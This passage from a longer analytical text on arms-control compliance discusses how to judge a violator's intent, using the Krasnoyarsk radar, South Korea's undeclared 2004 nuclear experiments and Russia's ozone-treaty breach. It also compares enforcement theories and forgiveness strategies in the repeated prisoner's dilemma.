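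American persistence therefore determined how much the Soviet Union had to give up. It was willing to do so because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic arms, lower military spending and more control over his generals, and an unfinished radar from Brezhnev's time stood in the way of all three. Podvig's documents show the same change of priorities in another programme. In 1985 the leadership sped up work on a space-based laser weapon, but by 1987 it saw the project as an obstacle to arms control, and by that September all work on the new spacecraft had stopped.

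The effect of either threat is harder to judge. The unconditional offer came a year after the Geneva review, under a different US president, when a declaration of material breach no longer looked imminent. The link to START fits the timing better, because in September 1989 Gorbachev still wanted the treaty and Bush had not yet relaxed the condition. Koch and colleagues think steady pressure at the highest level was probably the most effective American response, and that the general promise of a more productive relationship may have mattered most.

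America's allies had almost no influence on the result. They agreed that the radar was an illegal early-warning station but were unimpressed by the argument about a nationwide defence. The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so the allies' doubts did not weaken the American demand. Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that the allies would have insisted on demolition for more than six years if they had been parties to the treaty.

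## Judging intent when the evidence is ambiguous

The United States could leave the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar unsettled, but other disputes require a judgment about intent. Whether to punish a violator and how long to keep inspectors in the country depend partly on whether it wanted an advantage or made a mistake. Usually only the people under suspicion know for certain. GCSP's experts found no objective measure of intent, and they warned that a government can use a charge of bad intent to pursue aims unrelated to arms control.

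Governments judge intent even when the evidence is ambiguous. They can do so more carefully by assessing knowledge, purpose and authority separately, and by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if the rival explanation were true.

### Evidence of knowledge, purpose and authority

A forged logbook is strong evidence that the forger knew the rule. It is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme, since a scientist might forge the same logbook to hide an unauthorised experiment from a supervisor. Six kinds of evidence are useful in most cases:

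| Evidence | Bears mainly on | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Knowledge | False records or a scrubbed site suggest that somebody knew the rule, but not who knew it or what the work was for. |
| Fitness of the design | Purpose | A feature matters if the hostile use needs it and the innocent use does not, or the reverse. |
| Cost saved | Purpose | A claim to have saved money should survive a comparison with the price of the lawful alternative. |
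| Level of approval | Authority | Signatures, budgets and staffing show how high the decision went. |
| Related activities | Purpose | Work on warhead parts, explosives or missiles makes a hostile purpose likelier. |
| Timing of the admission | Knowledge and purpose | A party that confesses before anyone suspects it is more likely to have acted in good faith than one that confesses when caught. |

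In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson, who ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office, asked how to tell an inadvertent failure to declare nuclear material from an intentional one. He looked first for deliberate falsehoods and attempts at concealment. He then considered the type of material and activity, because a laboratory is less likely to forget to report work that could produce the explosive core of a bomb.

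Egypt's case shows how hard this test can be to apply. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear materials and experiments. Egypt answered that it had been unclear about its obligations, especially for small quantities used in research. Its scientists had published some of the work, which is evidence against an intent to hide it. But Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, called the excuse weak in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He added that if publication were a defence, any state could publish something about its clandestine experiments and later claim an oversight.

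Purpose is harder to judge because so much equipment is dual-use, serving both civilian and military ends. A laboratory that grows anthrax may be developing a vaccine or a weapon. The best clue is a feature that differs between the two uses, such as the tilt of the Krasnoyarsk antennas. Without such a feature, related activities may help. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Former IAEA Safeguards Director Pierre Goldschmidt Calls for Automatic Sanctions* gives Goldschmidt's list of these, which includes the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, ballistic missiles, and research on nuclear explosions. Each may be legal alone, but he thought several in one state should lead the IAEA to look harder.

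Cost is easier to check. In the invented case of the reprocessing plant, the foreign minister's explanation is probably false if shipping fuel abroad for twenty years would have cost less than the plant. Asking what the government thought it was risking also helps. Koch and colleagues asked in each case study what the violator hoped to gain and what consequences it expected. A government that expects only a mild protest may break a rule for a modest saving, as Soviet planners apparently did, but one that expects sanctions presumably wants something worth more.

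The size of a project helps show who authorised it. A reprocessing plant needs a ministry's money, so a cabinet that denies all knowledge of one is either lying or badly out of touch. A bench experiment may need only a laboratory director's permission, so a minister's signature would not be expected. The state is legally responsible either way. But if a laboratory acted alone, its government can help to put things right, whereas if the cabinet approved the breach, the people who decided to cheat are the ones now promising good behaviour.

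### What the timing of an admission is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much an admission should change anyone's mind. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, even dramatic evidence should not change the odds.

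The claim in this example is that a violator breached an agreement deliberately to gain an advantage. "Innocent" means any other explanation, including a knowing breach to save money. The numbers that follow are invented because nobody has enough cases to measure the real ones.

Suppose observers catch a party breaking the rule and think it 50% likely that the breach was a deliberate bid for advantage. The party then admits the breach, as 70% of deliberate violators and 90% of innocent ones would. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78, so the odds that the breach was deliberate fall from 1:1 to 0.78:1, and the probability falls to 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or 44%. The admission lowers the observers' estimate only slightly because most violators of either kind would confess once caught.

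Now suppose the party confesses before anyone detects the breach, and that 5% of deliberate violators would do so, compared with 50% of innocent ones. The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 0.1. From the same starting point, the probability of a deliberate bid falls to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

These results depend on the guesses behind them:

| Inputs | Admission after detection | Admission before detection |
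|---|---|---|
| As above | 44% | 9% |
| Observers start at 20% instead of 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Observers start at 80% | 76% | 29% |
| 25% of deliberate violators confess before detection, not 5% | 44% | 33% |
| 40% of deliberate violators confess before detection | 44% | 44% |

The last two rows matter most in practice. Deliberate violators seldom confess while they feel safe, but those that expect inspectors next month have good reason to confess first and get credit for it. If 40% of them would do so, an early confession is no better evidence of an unintentional breach than a late one. Observers should therefore ask when the party began to expect detection, as well as when detection happened.

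One easy mistake with this method is to ignore the silence that came before a late confession. The 44% is right if observers put the probability of a deliberate breach at 50% after discovering the breach and taking account of the party's failure to report it. If 50% was their estimate before they knew whether the party would come forward, the silence is evidence too, because 95% of deliberate violators and only 50% of innocent ones would have kept quiet. Assuming that both kinds are equally easy to catch, the ratio becomes (0.95 × 0.70) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90), or about 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%.

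Observers can also mistakenly count the same fact twice. They can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. A party that hides its work will nearly always confess late, so an observer who has counted the concealment has already counted most of the lateness.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's disclosures in 2004 raised all three questions of intent. As a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Korea had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a safeguards agreement in force since 1975 required it to report its nuclear material to the IAEA. In February 2004 it brought into force an Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors more information and wider access, so they could now take samples that might reveal traces of old experiments.

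On 23 August 2004, South Korea's government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory, had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for a power reactor needs about 3% uranium-235, and a bomb needs far more. The government said the scientists had made only milligrams of enriched uranium, without its knowledge (IAEA, 2004).

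Inspectors arrived a week later and returned twice that autumn, and the list of undeclared work grew. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives these details:

| Activity | Date | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 grams of uranium oxide powder, barely enriched | South Korea declared it in October 2004, after the IAEA asked about published information |
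| Plutonium separation | 1982 | 0.7 grams of plutonium in the irradiated fuel; South Korea thought the scientists had extracted under 0.04 grams | Inspectors found traces in 1997, and South Korea admitted the work in March 2004 |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kilograms, not enriched | South Korea disclosed it during the inspections |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 0.2 grams, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% | South Korea declared it in August 2004 |

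The inspectors confirmed much of South Korea's account. Their first samples matched the 10% average, and their calculations were consistent with the reported enrichment levels. They judged that the plutonium work was a single experiment, and sample analysis showed that it took place no later than 1982. They found no sign that any of the experiments had continued. They could not confirm how much uranium metal KAERI had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. They also could not explain at the time why material that supposedly came from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment that does not occur in a mine.

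The evidence that KAERI acted knowingly is strong. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 placed the test fuel inside a research reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it to extract plutonium. The following year South Korea reported the same fuel as discarded and never irradiated. It did not acknowledge any plutonium work when the IAEA asked in 1999. It refused visits to the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, though these refusals broke no rule because the Additional Protocol was not yet in force. It let inspectors in in March 2004 but did not allow samples. It also kept saying, falsely, that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

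It is less clear whether ministers knew. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes concluded in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004) that KAERI had hidden the enrichment from its supervisors at the science ministry. KAERI confessed to them in late June 2004, when the first declaration under the protocol was almost due and sampling would probably have exposed the work. Kang and his colleagues also thought the ministry had not known about the plutonium experiment until 2003, although American intelligence circles had heard rumours since the early 1980s. So the officials who misled the IAEA about the lasers may have been passing on what KAERI told them.

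This timing also makes the enrichment confession weaker evidence. South Korea declared the experiment before inspectors found it, but KAERI came forward because it expected them to find it. The confession therefore falls somewhere between the two cases in the Bayesian example. The plutonium admission is much weaker evidence because it came more than six years after inspectors found the first traces.

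The South Korean government said it had neither known of nor authorised the experiments. It told the inspectors that only KAERI's president, Chang In Soon, had approved the laser work, which involved some 14 scientists. Chang said "We have no ambition beyond science", according to POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea’s Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004). The IAEA counted at least ten related experiments with uranium between 1993 and 2000. It is generous to say that the scientists acted alone, because the project ran for years under the head of a government institute, but it may still be true that no minister approved it.

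The amounts produced are the best evidence of KAERI's purpose. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and KAERI had produced less than a gram of each. Kang and colleagues noted that the laser work began as an attempt to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and that making uranium for weapons would have taken much larger equipment. The plutonium was about 98% plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want, but this is less incriminating than it looks because any short irradiation of uranium gives a similar result.

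The 1982 plutonium experiment is harder to excuse than the laser enrichment in 2000. South Korea had tried to obtain a nuclear weapons capability in the early 1970s and, reportedly, again around 1980, until American pressure stopped it. The plutonium experiment took place close to that second attempt. South Korea said the scientists were satisfying their curiosity, but it had kept no operating records or technical reports that could support the claim. The enrichment in 2000 seems more likely to have come from curiosity and ambition inside a poorly supervised laboratory than from a government plan for weapons.

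### Concern without a finding

The IAEA's Board of Governors discussed the case on 26 November 2004. The chair concluded that the failure to report the activities was "of serious concern", but also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated actively and taken corrective steps (IAEA, 2004). The Board passed no resolution and did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

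The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The agency's statute would have required the Board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, so by not making one, it kept the case within the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Agency Rebukes South Korea* (2004) called the criticism relatively mild and said that the Board had spared Seoul a humiliation.

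Politics influenced the Board's decision. Goldschmidt, who was then in charge of safeguards, later wrote that South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and that political considerations had dominated the decision. South Korea was taking part in talks to end North Korea's nuclear programme, and a report to the Council would have been embarrassing. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) describes a split in Washington. Korea specialists at the State Department did not want the Board to treat an ally like Iran. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, suggested that reporting South Korea could help show that it was not seeking weapons, though some suspected him of wanting a precedent to use against Iran. At the Board meeting, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting.

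Later inspections supported the milder reading of South Korea's intentions. In its assessment for 2007, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. That conclusion came three years after the Board had to choose, so it cannot show that the Board had enough evidence in 2004.

### The charge of double standards

The IAEA issued its reports on South Korea and Iran within a week of each other. According to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), South Korea had admitted to every kind of violation the IAEA had found in Iran up to 2003, and had also enriched uranium to a level that only an interest in weapons could explain. Yet Iran faced an indefinite investigation, while South Korea received no penalty. The enrichment claim is overstated, since some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium and South Korea's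 enrichment peaked at 77% in a tiny sample. The broader complaint about unequal treatment is fair enough to need an answer. Kang and colleagues, who did not believe that Seoul wanted a bomb, had predicted in September 2004 that the affair would expose South Korea and its allies to accusations of hypocrisy.

The IAEA Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Carlson thought the non-compliance was already clear in 2003, and that the Board held back because it feared the consequences and wanted to give negotiations a chance.

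Carlson compared seven cases on five factors. South Korea and Iran had both produced fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, without declaring it, but they differed in ways that bear on purpose. In South Korea he saw no evidence of a weapons purpose, no programme with possible weapons elements, no intention to scale up production and no obstruction of inspectors. He judged that Iran had a programme with possible weapons elements, intended to scale up production and had obstructed inspectors. The IAEA was still investigating whether there was evidence of a weapons purpose in Iran, including its past weapons work.

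Carlson's "no" on obstruction is the weakest of these judgments. He was thinking mainly of how states behave after detection, and South Korea did cooperate well from August 2004. But for almost two years before that, it had kept inspectors or their sampling kits out of the laser centre. Carlson later told Findlay in an interview that such a delay could have given South Korea time to erase the evidence, and that its position, though legally defensible, looked suspicious.

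These differences are a good reason to treat the two countries differently after a finding of non-compliance, but not to withhold the finding from one of them. Goldschmidt agreed that South Korea showed no sign of military involvement or of a policy of concealment, but he still thought the Board should have found it in non-compliance. The Board could have done so gently, as it had with Libya in March 2004, when it found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya had been working towards a nuclear bomb, and its relations with the West improved after the finding.

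Carlson rejected such a strict approach, arguing that the Board should reserve the term "non-compliance" for breaches that could matter for the spread of weapons, since otherwise trivial cases would overwhelm the Security Council. The concern is reasonable, and Ifft likewise distinguished technical or unintentional violations from politically important ones and from militarily significant ones. But South Korea's undeclared enrichment and plutonium separation, with false reports to conceal the plutonium, were not trivial. By Carlson's own standard, if a state intentionally fails to declare nuclear material, its purpose is presumed not to be peaceful unless the state can show otherwise. South Korea did much to rebut that presumption, but mostly after it had come forward. The Board's leniency also seems to have carried over to Egypt's case, which it handled in the same way three months later.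 Goldschmidt thought the South Korean precedent had probably influenced that decision.

### Acting before anyone has settled the question

Acton (2009), in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, objected to giving intent so much weight. Acton argued that the IAEA's inspectors do not and cannot assess intentions, so debates about enforcement become unresolvable arguments over ambiguous activities, which makes decisive action less likely. Carlson's remedy was for governments to use a lower standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, because a state is unlikely to be caught making a bomb.

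A simpler precaution is to sort the possible responses before arguing about intent. For each response, the parties ask whether it would be right under both the most innocent and the most hostile plausible explanations. If so, they can take it before resolving the dispute over intent.

Much of what the IAEA did in South Korea passes this test. It sealed the dismantled equipment and the nuclear material, took samples, interviewed scientists and asked for missing records, and South Korea corrected its reports. These steps were right whether those responsible were curious scientists or a government that wanted a bomb. A formal finding of breach also passes, because the safeguards agreement required South Korea to report the material whatever its scientists intended.

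Other responses depend on intent. Sanctions, years of extra inspections and an end to nuclear trade might be reasonable against a government that wanted weapons but excessive against one that supervised its laboratories badly. To choose among these responses, the parties need to estimate the probability of a deliberate bid for weapons and compare the harm from the two possible errors. Acting makes sense if the probability of a deliberate bid, multiplied by the harm of wrongly holding back, exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm of wrongly acting. If holding back from a deliberate violator would be four times as harmful as punishing an innocent party, the threshold is 20%. The party that confessed after detection, at 44%, is above that threshold, and the one that came forward early, at 9%, is below it.

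With different guesses, the early confessor's figure could rise to 33% and cross the threshold too. When the answer depends on such a guess, the parties do better to start with measures they can lift later, and meanwhile look for evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

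## Deciding how hard to respond

Once parties have judged how likely it is that a breach was deliberate, they must choose a response, from a private complaint to an arms build-up. Political scientists and lawyers have argued about this choice for more than sixty years. Some hold that governments cheat when they gain from it, so the other parties must penalize it heavily, while others hold that most governments that break a treaty never planned to, and that punishing them damages the agreement and achieves little.

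### Why detection alone does not deter

Around 1960, the American debate on arms control was largely about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Fred Iklé, a political scientist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what would happen after a violation was detected. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He made the case to a wider audience in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) sets out and updates in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*.

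Iklé doubted that most of the usual penalties would work. He thought world opinion would do little because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious government, but the injured country would soon want to return to policies it cared about more. That left military measures, and he distinguished those that only restore the balance from those that go further. If one country tests in secret, the other can restore the balance by resuming its own tests. Iklé summed up the cheater's position in that case as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheater has risked nothing.

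Suppose a breach is worth 10 units to the violator if nobody notices, and the other parties take away the whole gain if they do. Even with a 90% chance of detection, the violator gains 1 unit on average and never ends up worse off. To make the breach a losing bet on average, the others must also impose a penalty of more than about 1.1 units if the chance of detection is 90%, 10 units if it is 50%, and 40 units if it is 20%. Mild responses therefore deter breaches only where inspection is very good.

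Iklé thought that such a penalty would also burden the injured country, which would need to show in advance that it was ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

Soviet planners expected the Americans to find the Krasnoyarsk radar but built it anyway because they expected a mild reaction. Koch and colleagues found that fear of detection had some effect on Weimar Germany and Iraq, but far from enough to prevent violations. They recommend that before signing an agreement, governments work out which violations are most likely and how they would respond.

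Their cases also show why the double sacrifice is hard to promise. In three of the four, the violator generally cared much more about keeping what it had than the enforcers cared about taking it away. Agreements with many parties make this worse, because most may be in no danger. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

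Iklé's reasoning is weak when the violator's intent is in dispute. He thought a violation should dispel any doubts about the violator's aims and that the injured country should rearm accordingly. That may be right when a government secretly builds bombs, but it would have been an absurd response to South Korea's 0.2 grams of enriched uranium.

### Managing breaches instead of punishing them

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes started from the opposite assumption, that governments generally try to keep their agreements. They admitted that nobody can prove this by counting cases of compliance and violation. Iraq, for instance, had invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it had also respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia every day for years, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. They still found the assumption plausible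 because officials seldom have time to recalculate whether each rule is worth obeying, governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and most people in public office feel bound by the law.

If so, deliberate violations should be rare, and most breaches should have other causes. Chayes and Chayes named three:

- Ambiguity. Negotiators often settle an argument with words that each side can read its own way, and new technology raises questions that nobody foresaw.
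- Incapacity. A government can promise to cut pollution, but factories and drivers cause the pollution, and many governments lack the inspectors, data or money to control them.
- Delay. Large economic changes take years, so a country may be in breach today while moving steadily towards compliance.

The parties can address the causes of a breach by clarifying the rule, paying for technical help, allowing more time, and publishing enough information for everyone to see who is behind. Chayes and Chayes regarded sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. American police, for example, tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the roads still work. The acceptable level is higher where the other parties rely more on the promise, as with nuclear weapons.

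The authors, who were lawyers, suggested treating the three causes as defences that a party raises after an apparent breach. This is useful for examining an admission because the other parties can test each defence. A party that pleads incapacity, for example, is denying that it breached on purpose, but not that it knew about the breach. The plea should fail if the party had the money and spent it on something else.

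Chayes and Chayes accepted that the Krasnoyarsk radar fitted none of these defences. They also reported that the Soviet Union had earlier put similar radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably too far for the treaty's requirement that they stand on the periphery, and that the United States did not react. Some observers thought this had encouraged Moscow to build the next one even further inland, which would be a reason not to tolerate breaches. The United States had also tested the limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos, although it had promised not to conceal them deliberately.

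### The objection from shallow treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but denied that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district have probably switched to easier music.

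Governments also choose which treaties to sign. If they expect little enforcement, they sign treaties that require little, and then comply. Compliance rates leave out what Downs and colleagues called depth, which is how far a treaty makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, for example, let each superpower increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%.

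They used a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper cuts need stronger punishment. Both countries gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the shared benefit. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is not specific to tariffs. The punishment needs to exceed what the violator gained, but it does not need to match the harm to the victim or copy the violation.

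Deliberate breaches should therefore be more common under ambitious treaties, and Downs and colleagues found some. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and Japan built one battleship 95% heavier than it had announced, which confusion about the rules can hardly explain. Their oil tanker case is more encouraging. Limits on how much oil ships could discharge failed for over twenty years, but compliance became almost perfect after governments required special ballast tanks and let ports detain any ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the ship's operator about $20,000 a day.

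The selection argument is sound, so a high rate of compliance cannot by itself justify a soft response. But the argument does not prove that a harsh response works. Downs and colleagues conceded that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though they suspected that the Soviet collapse had made those cuts easier than they looked. They also conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

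### Russia and the ozone treaty

Russia's breach of the Montreal Protocol is a good test of both views because Russia reported the problem itself. Governments agreed in this 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialised countries had to stop making and using the main ones by 1 January 1996.

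Russia warned the other parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline, and by May 1995 it was telling them that it would. The treaty had a procedure for countries to report their own difficulties. Russia had not formally invoked it, but the treaty's Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments, decided to treat Russia's statements as a self-report, according to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996). The admission came before the breach, since in December 1995 the parties found that Russia was still in compliance and expected it to fall out of compliance the next month (UN Environment Programme, *Decision VII/18*).

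Russia broke its commitments mainly because it lacked the capacity to meet them. Its economy had collapsed, its factories had not converted to substitutes, and it had met earlier targets only because industrial output had slumped. Some of its legal excuses were weaker. Russia's minister argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, although Russia itself had ratified the stricter London amendments in January 1992.

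Russia asked for up to five more years, for money, and for no new limits on its exports. The other parties gave it a mixture:

| What Russia wanted | What the parties decided in December 1995 |
|---|---|
| A grace period | No formal extension, though they accepted that the phase-out would be gradual |
| Money and technical help | A recommendation to provide it, with payments to depend on Russia answering the committee's questions |
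| No new trade limits | Permission to export to certain former Soviet states, which had to keep the chemicals and not resell them; by implication, no sales to other industralised countries |

Russia objected that the parties had used their harshest measure before trying milder ones, and demanded a vote. The parties adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway, reasoning that one objector does not prevent a consensus. Some of the pressure was self-interested, since some developing countries that competed with Russia for sales of these chemicals had pushed for a wider export ban.

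The money probably mattered more than the trade limits, which Werksman considered vague. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, released its grants in stages and made the second stage conditional on satisfactory answers from Russia. In 1998 the donors added more money. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, ten countries had pledged $19 million, on top of $10 million from the fund, to compensate the producers for closing.

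That year the parties also added a threat to the help. According to UNEP's *Decision X/26*, Russia's consumption of CFCs, weighted by damage to ozone, had fallen from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Russia promised to end production and consumption of the main chemicals by June 2000. The others would treat it like a party in good standing as long as it kept to its timetable, and would consider cutting off its trade in the chemicals if it did not. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. Data for 2001 confirmed that it had completely phased out the main chemicals, and in *Decision XIV/35* (UNEP, 2002) the parties commended its efforts.

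The case supports Chayes and Chayes on the cause of the breach. Punishment alone could not have built new factories. The treaty's own experts thought that doing nothing might even have sped up the phase-out by bankrupting the producers, but thousands of people would have lost their jobs. Yet the parties combined help with pressure. They rationed the money, limited exports and refused to rewrite the deadline. Russia also had little to gain from leaving, because the treaty restricted trade with non-members. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, since Russian industry was shrinking anyway.

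Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol was a deep treaty, citing economists who found that many countries would have made similar cuts without it. That may be true of rich countries with substitutes ready. But the obligation was expensive for Russia in 1996, and Russia still eventually complied, about five years late. Such a delay is tolerable when the harm builds up slowly, but it would not be if the party were giving up a weapon.

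### What mistakes do to retaliation

Chayes and Chayes feared that punishing minor breaches could start what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called "a long echo of alternating retaliations". The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game that Axelrod made famous, shows how this happens and what stops it.

Two players each choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores points as follows:

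| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they expect to meet many times, each can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by threatening to retaliate.

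Suppose that each player has a 1% chance in every round of doing the opposite of what it intended, and that the other cannot tell an accident from a choice. The harshest threat is permanent retaliation, under which a player cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. The chance that at least one player slips in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. From then on, each player scores about 1 point per round.

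Tit for tat is milder. A player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Anna defects against Ben by accident. In the next round Ben defects in response, while Anna cooperates because Ben had cooperated. They then take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. That accident is as likely to lock them into mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so they average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.25 points per round.

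Generous tit for tat ends these feuds by sometimes letting a defection pass. If both players forgive one defection in ten, chosen at random, their average score rises to about 2.91. If they forgive one in three, it rises to 2.97. Forgiving more often than that rewards deliberate defection. A player who defects once on purpose gains 2 points, by scoring 5 instead of 3. If it then goes back to cooperating and the other player retaliates once, it loses 3. When the other player forgives a third of the time, the average loss is 2, which cancels the gain, and any more forgiveness makes the loss smaller than the gain.

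Contrite tit for tat instead relies on the wrongdoer to accept punishment without retaliating. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating in the next round, while the other player defects as punishment. If Anna defects by accident, she scores 5 and Ben scores 0. In the next round Ben defects, Anna cooperates, and the scores are reversed. Then both go back to cooperating. Each accident lowers each player's total by only 1 point compared with unbroken cooperation, and their long-run average is about 2.98 points per round.

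Contrition is a fair model of a useful admission. The wrongdoer admits that it committed the breach, accepts a limited penalty and does not treat the penalty as a new offence. An apology that comes with a threat to retaliate against any sanctions does not qualify. Admitting the breach is essential because contrition fails if the players disagree about who broke the rule. If Ben wrongly believes that Anna defected and punishes her, she sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack and strikes back.

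Contrition also makes motive less important. A player who defects on purpose and then accepts the penalty gains 2 points and loses 3, so they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. As long as the penalty is larger than the gain, Ben doesn't need to know whether Anna defected by accident or on purpose. But he does need to notice the breach. If he would catch fewer than two in three breaches, the average penalty drops below 2 points, and Anna gains on average by defecting on purpose.

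### Two experiments on forgiveness and intent

People play somewhat as this theory suggests. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player something and gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times as much. In the main versions, a computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1 in 8. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not their partner's.

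People cooperated about a third of the time when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which theory predicts that cooperation cannot last. They cooperated about half the time when the benefit was twice the cost, and about 60% of the time when it was higher still. In a version without errors, they cooperated close to 80% of the time. Where cooperation could last, the players who did well were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they returned to cooperation after punishing.

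A follow-up, *It's the Thought That Counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), kept the errors but showed players what their partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose to roughly the level of games without errors. Most players responded only to their partner's intention, and they used simpler strategies because they no longer had to look for a pattern over several rounds.

There were exceptions. When cooperation was very profitable, some players overlooked an attempted defection if the computer had changed it to cooperation, and some used an accidental defection as an excuse to defect when cooperation was barely profitable, even though they could see it was an accident. Governments sometimes do much the same. Pentagon officials who wanted to get rid of the ABM Treaty were the most eager to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach.

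So reliable knowledge of intent is valuable, and a party that breaches an agreement by mistake has good reason to help others verify the mistake. But players in the second experiment learned their partner's intentions from a computer that was always accurate, whereas a government gets its explanation from the party it suspects.

### From players to governments

The games leave out several things that matter between states:

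- A game lasts for many rounds with the same stakes. An arms control dispute may last ten years and amount to one round, and a successful breach can change all later ones. A country that waits for a second defection before responding may find that the first produced a bomb.
- The players have equal and known payoffs. Governments often misjudge how much a forbidden weapon is worth to the other side.
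- Accidents in the game happen at a fixed rate. Real parties can reduce their mistakes by supervising their laboratories, so forgiving every accident weakens the reason to take care.
- Two players can punish only each other. In a treaty with many parties, copying the violation also injures the innocent ones, and the law restricts it for that reason.
- A government is not one player. Its scientists may commit the breach, its diplomats explain it and its taxpayers bear the sanctions.

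Downs and colleagues added that leaders may not want strong penalties. They suggested that politicians set the penalties for breaking trade rules high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that they can still cheat when a powerful industry demands it.

For these reasons, figures such as 2.97 and 2.98 are not evidence about real treaties. The qualitative result is more dependable. Where mistakes are possible, a limited penalty that ends once the wrongdoer has accepted it does better than permanent hostility or automatic retaliation in kind.

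### How heavily to penalise an admission

A party that has secretly broken a rule will compare the consequences of confessing with those of keeping quiet. Heavy penalties for confessed breaches discourage confession, and light ones may encourage the breach. The solution is to penalise confessed and concealed breaches differently, and Iklé's problem with restoration shows how.

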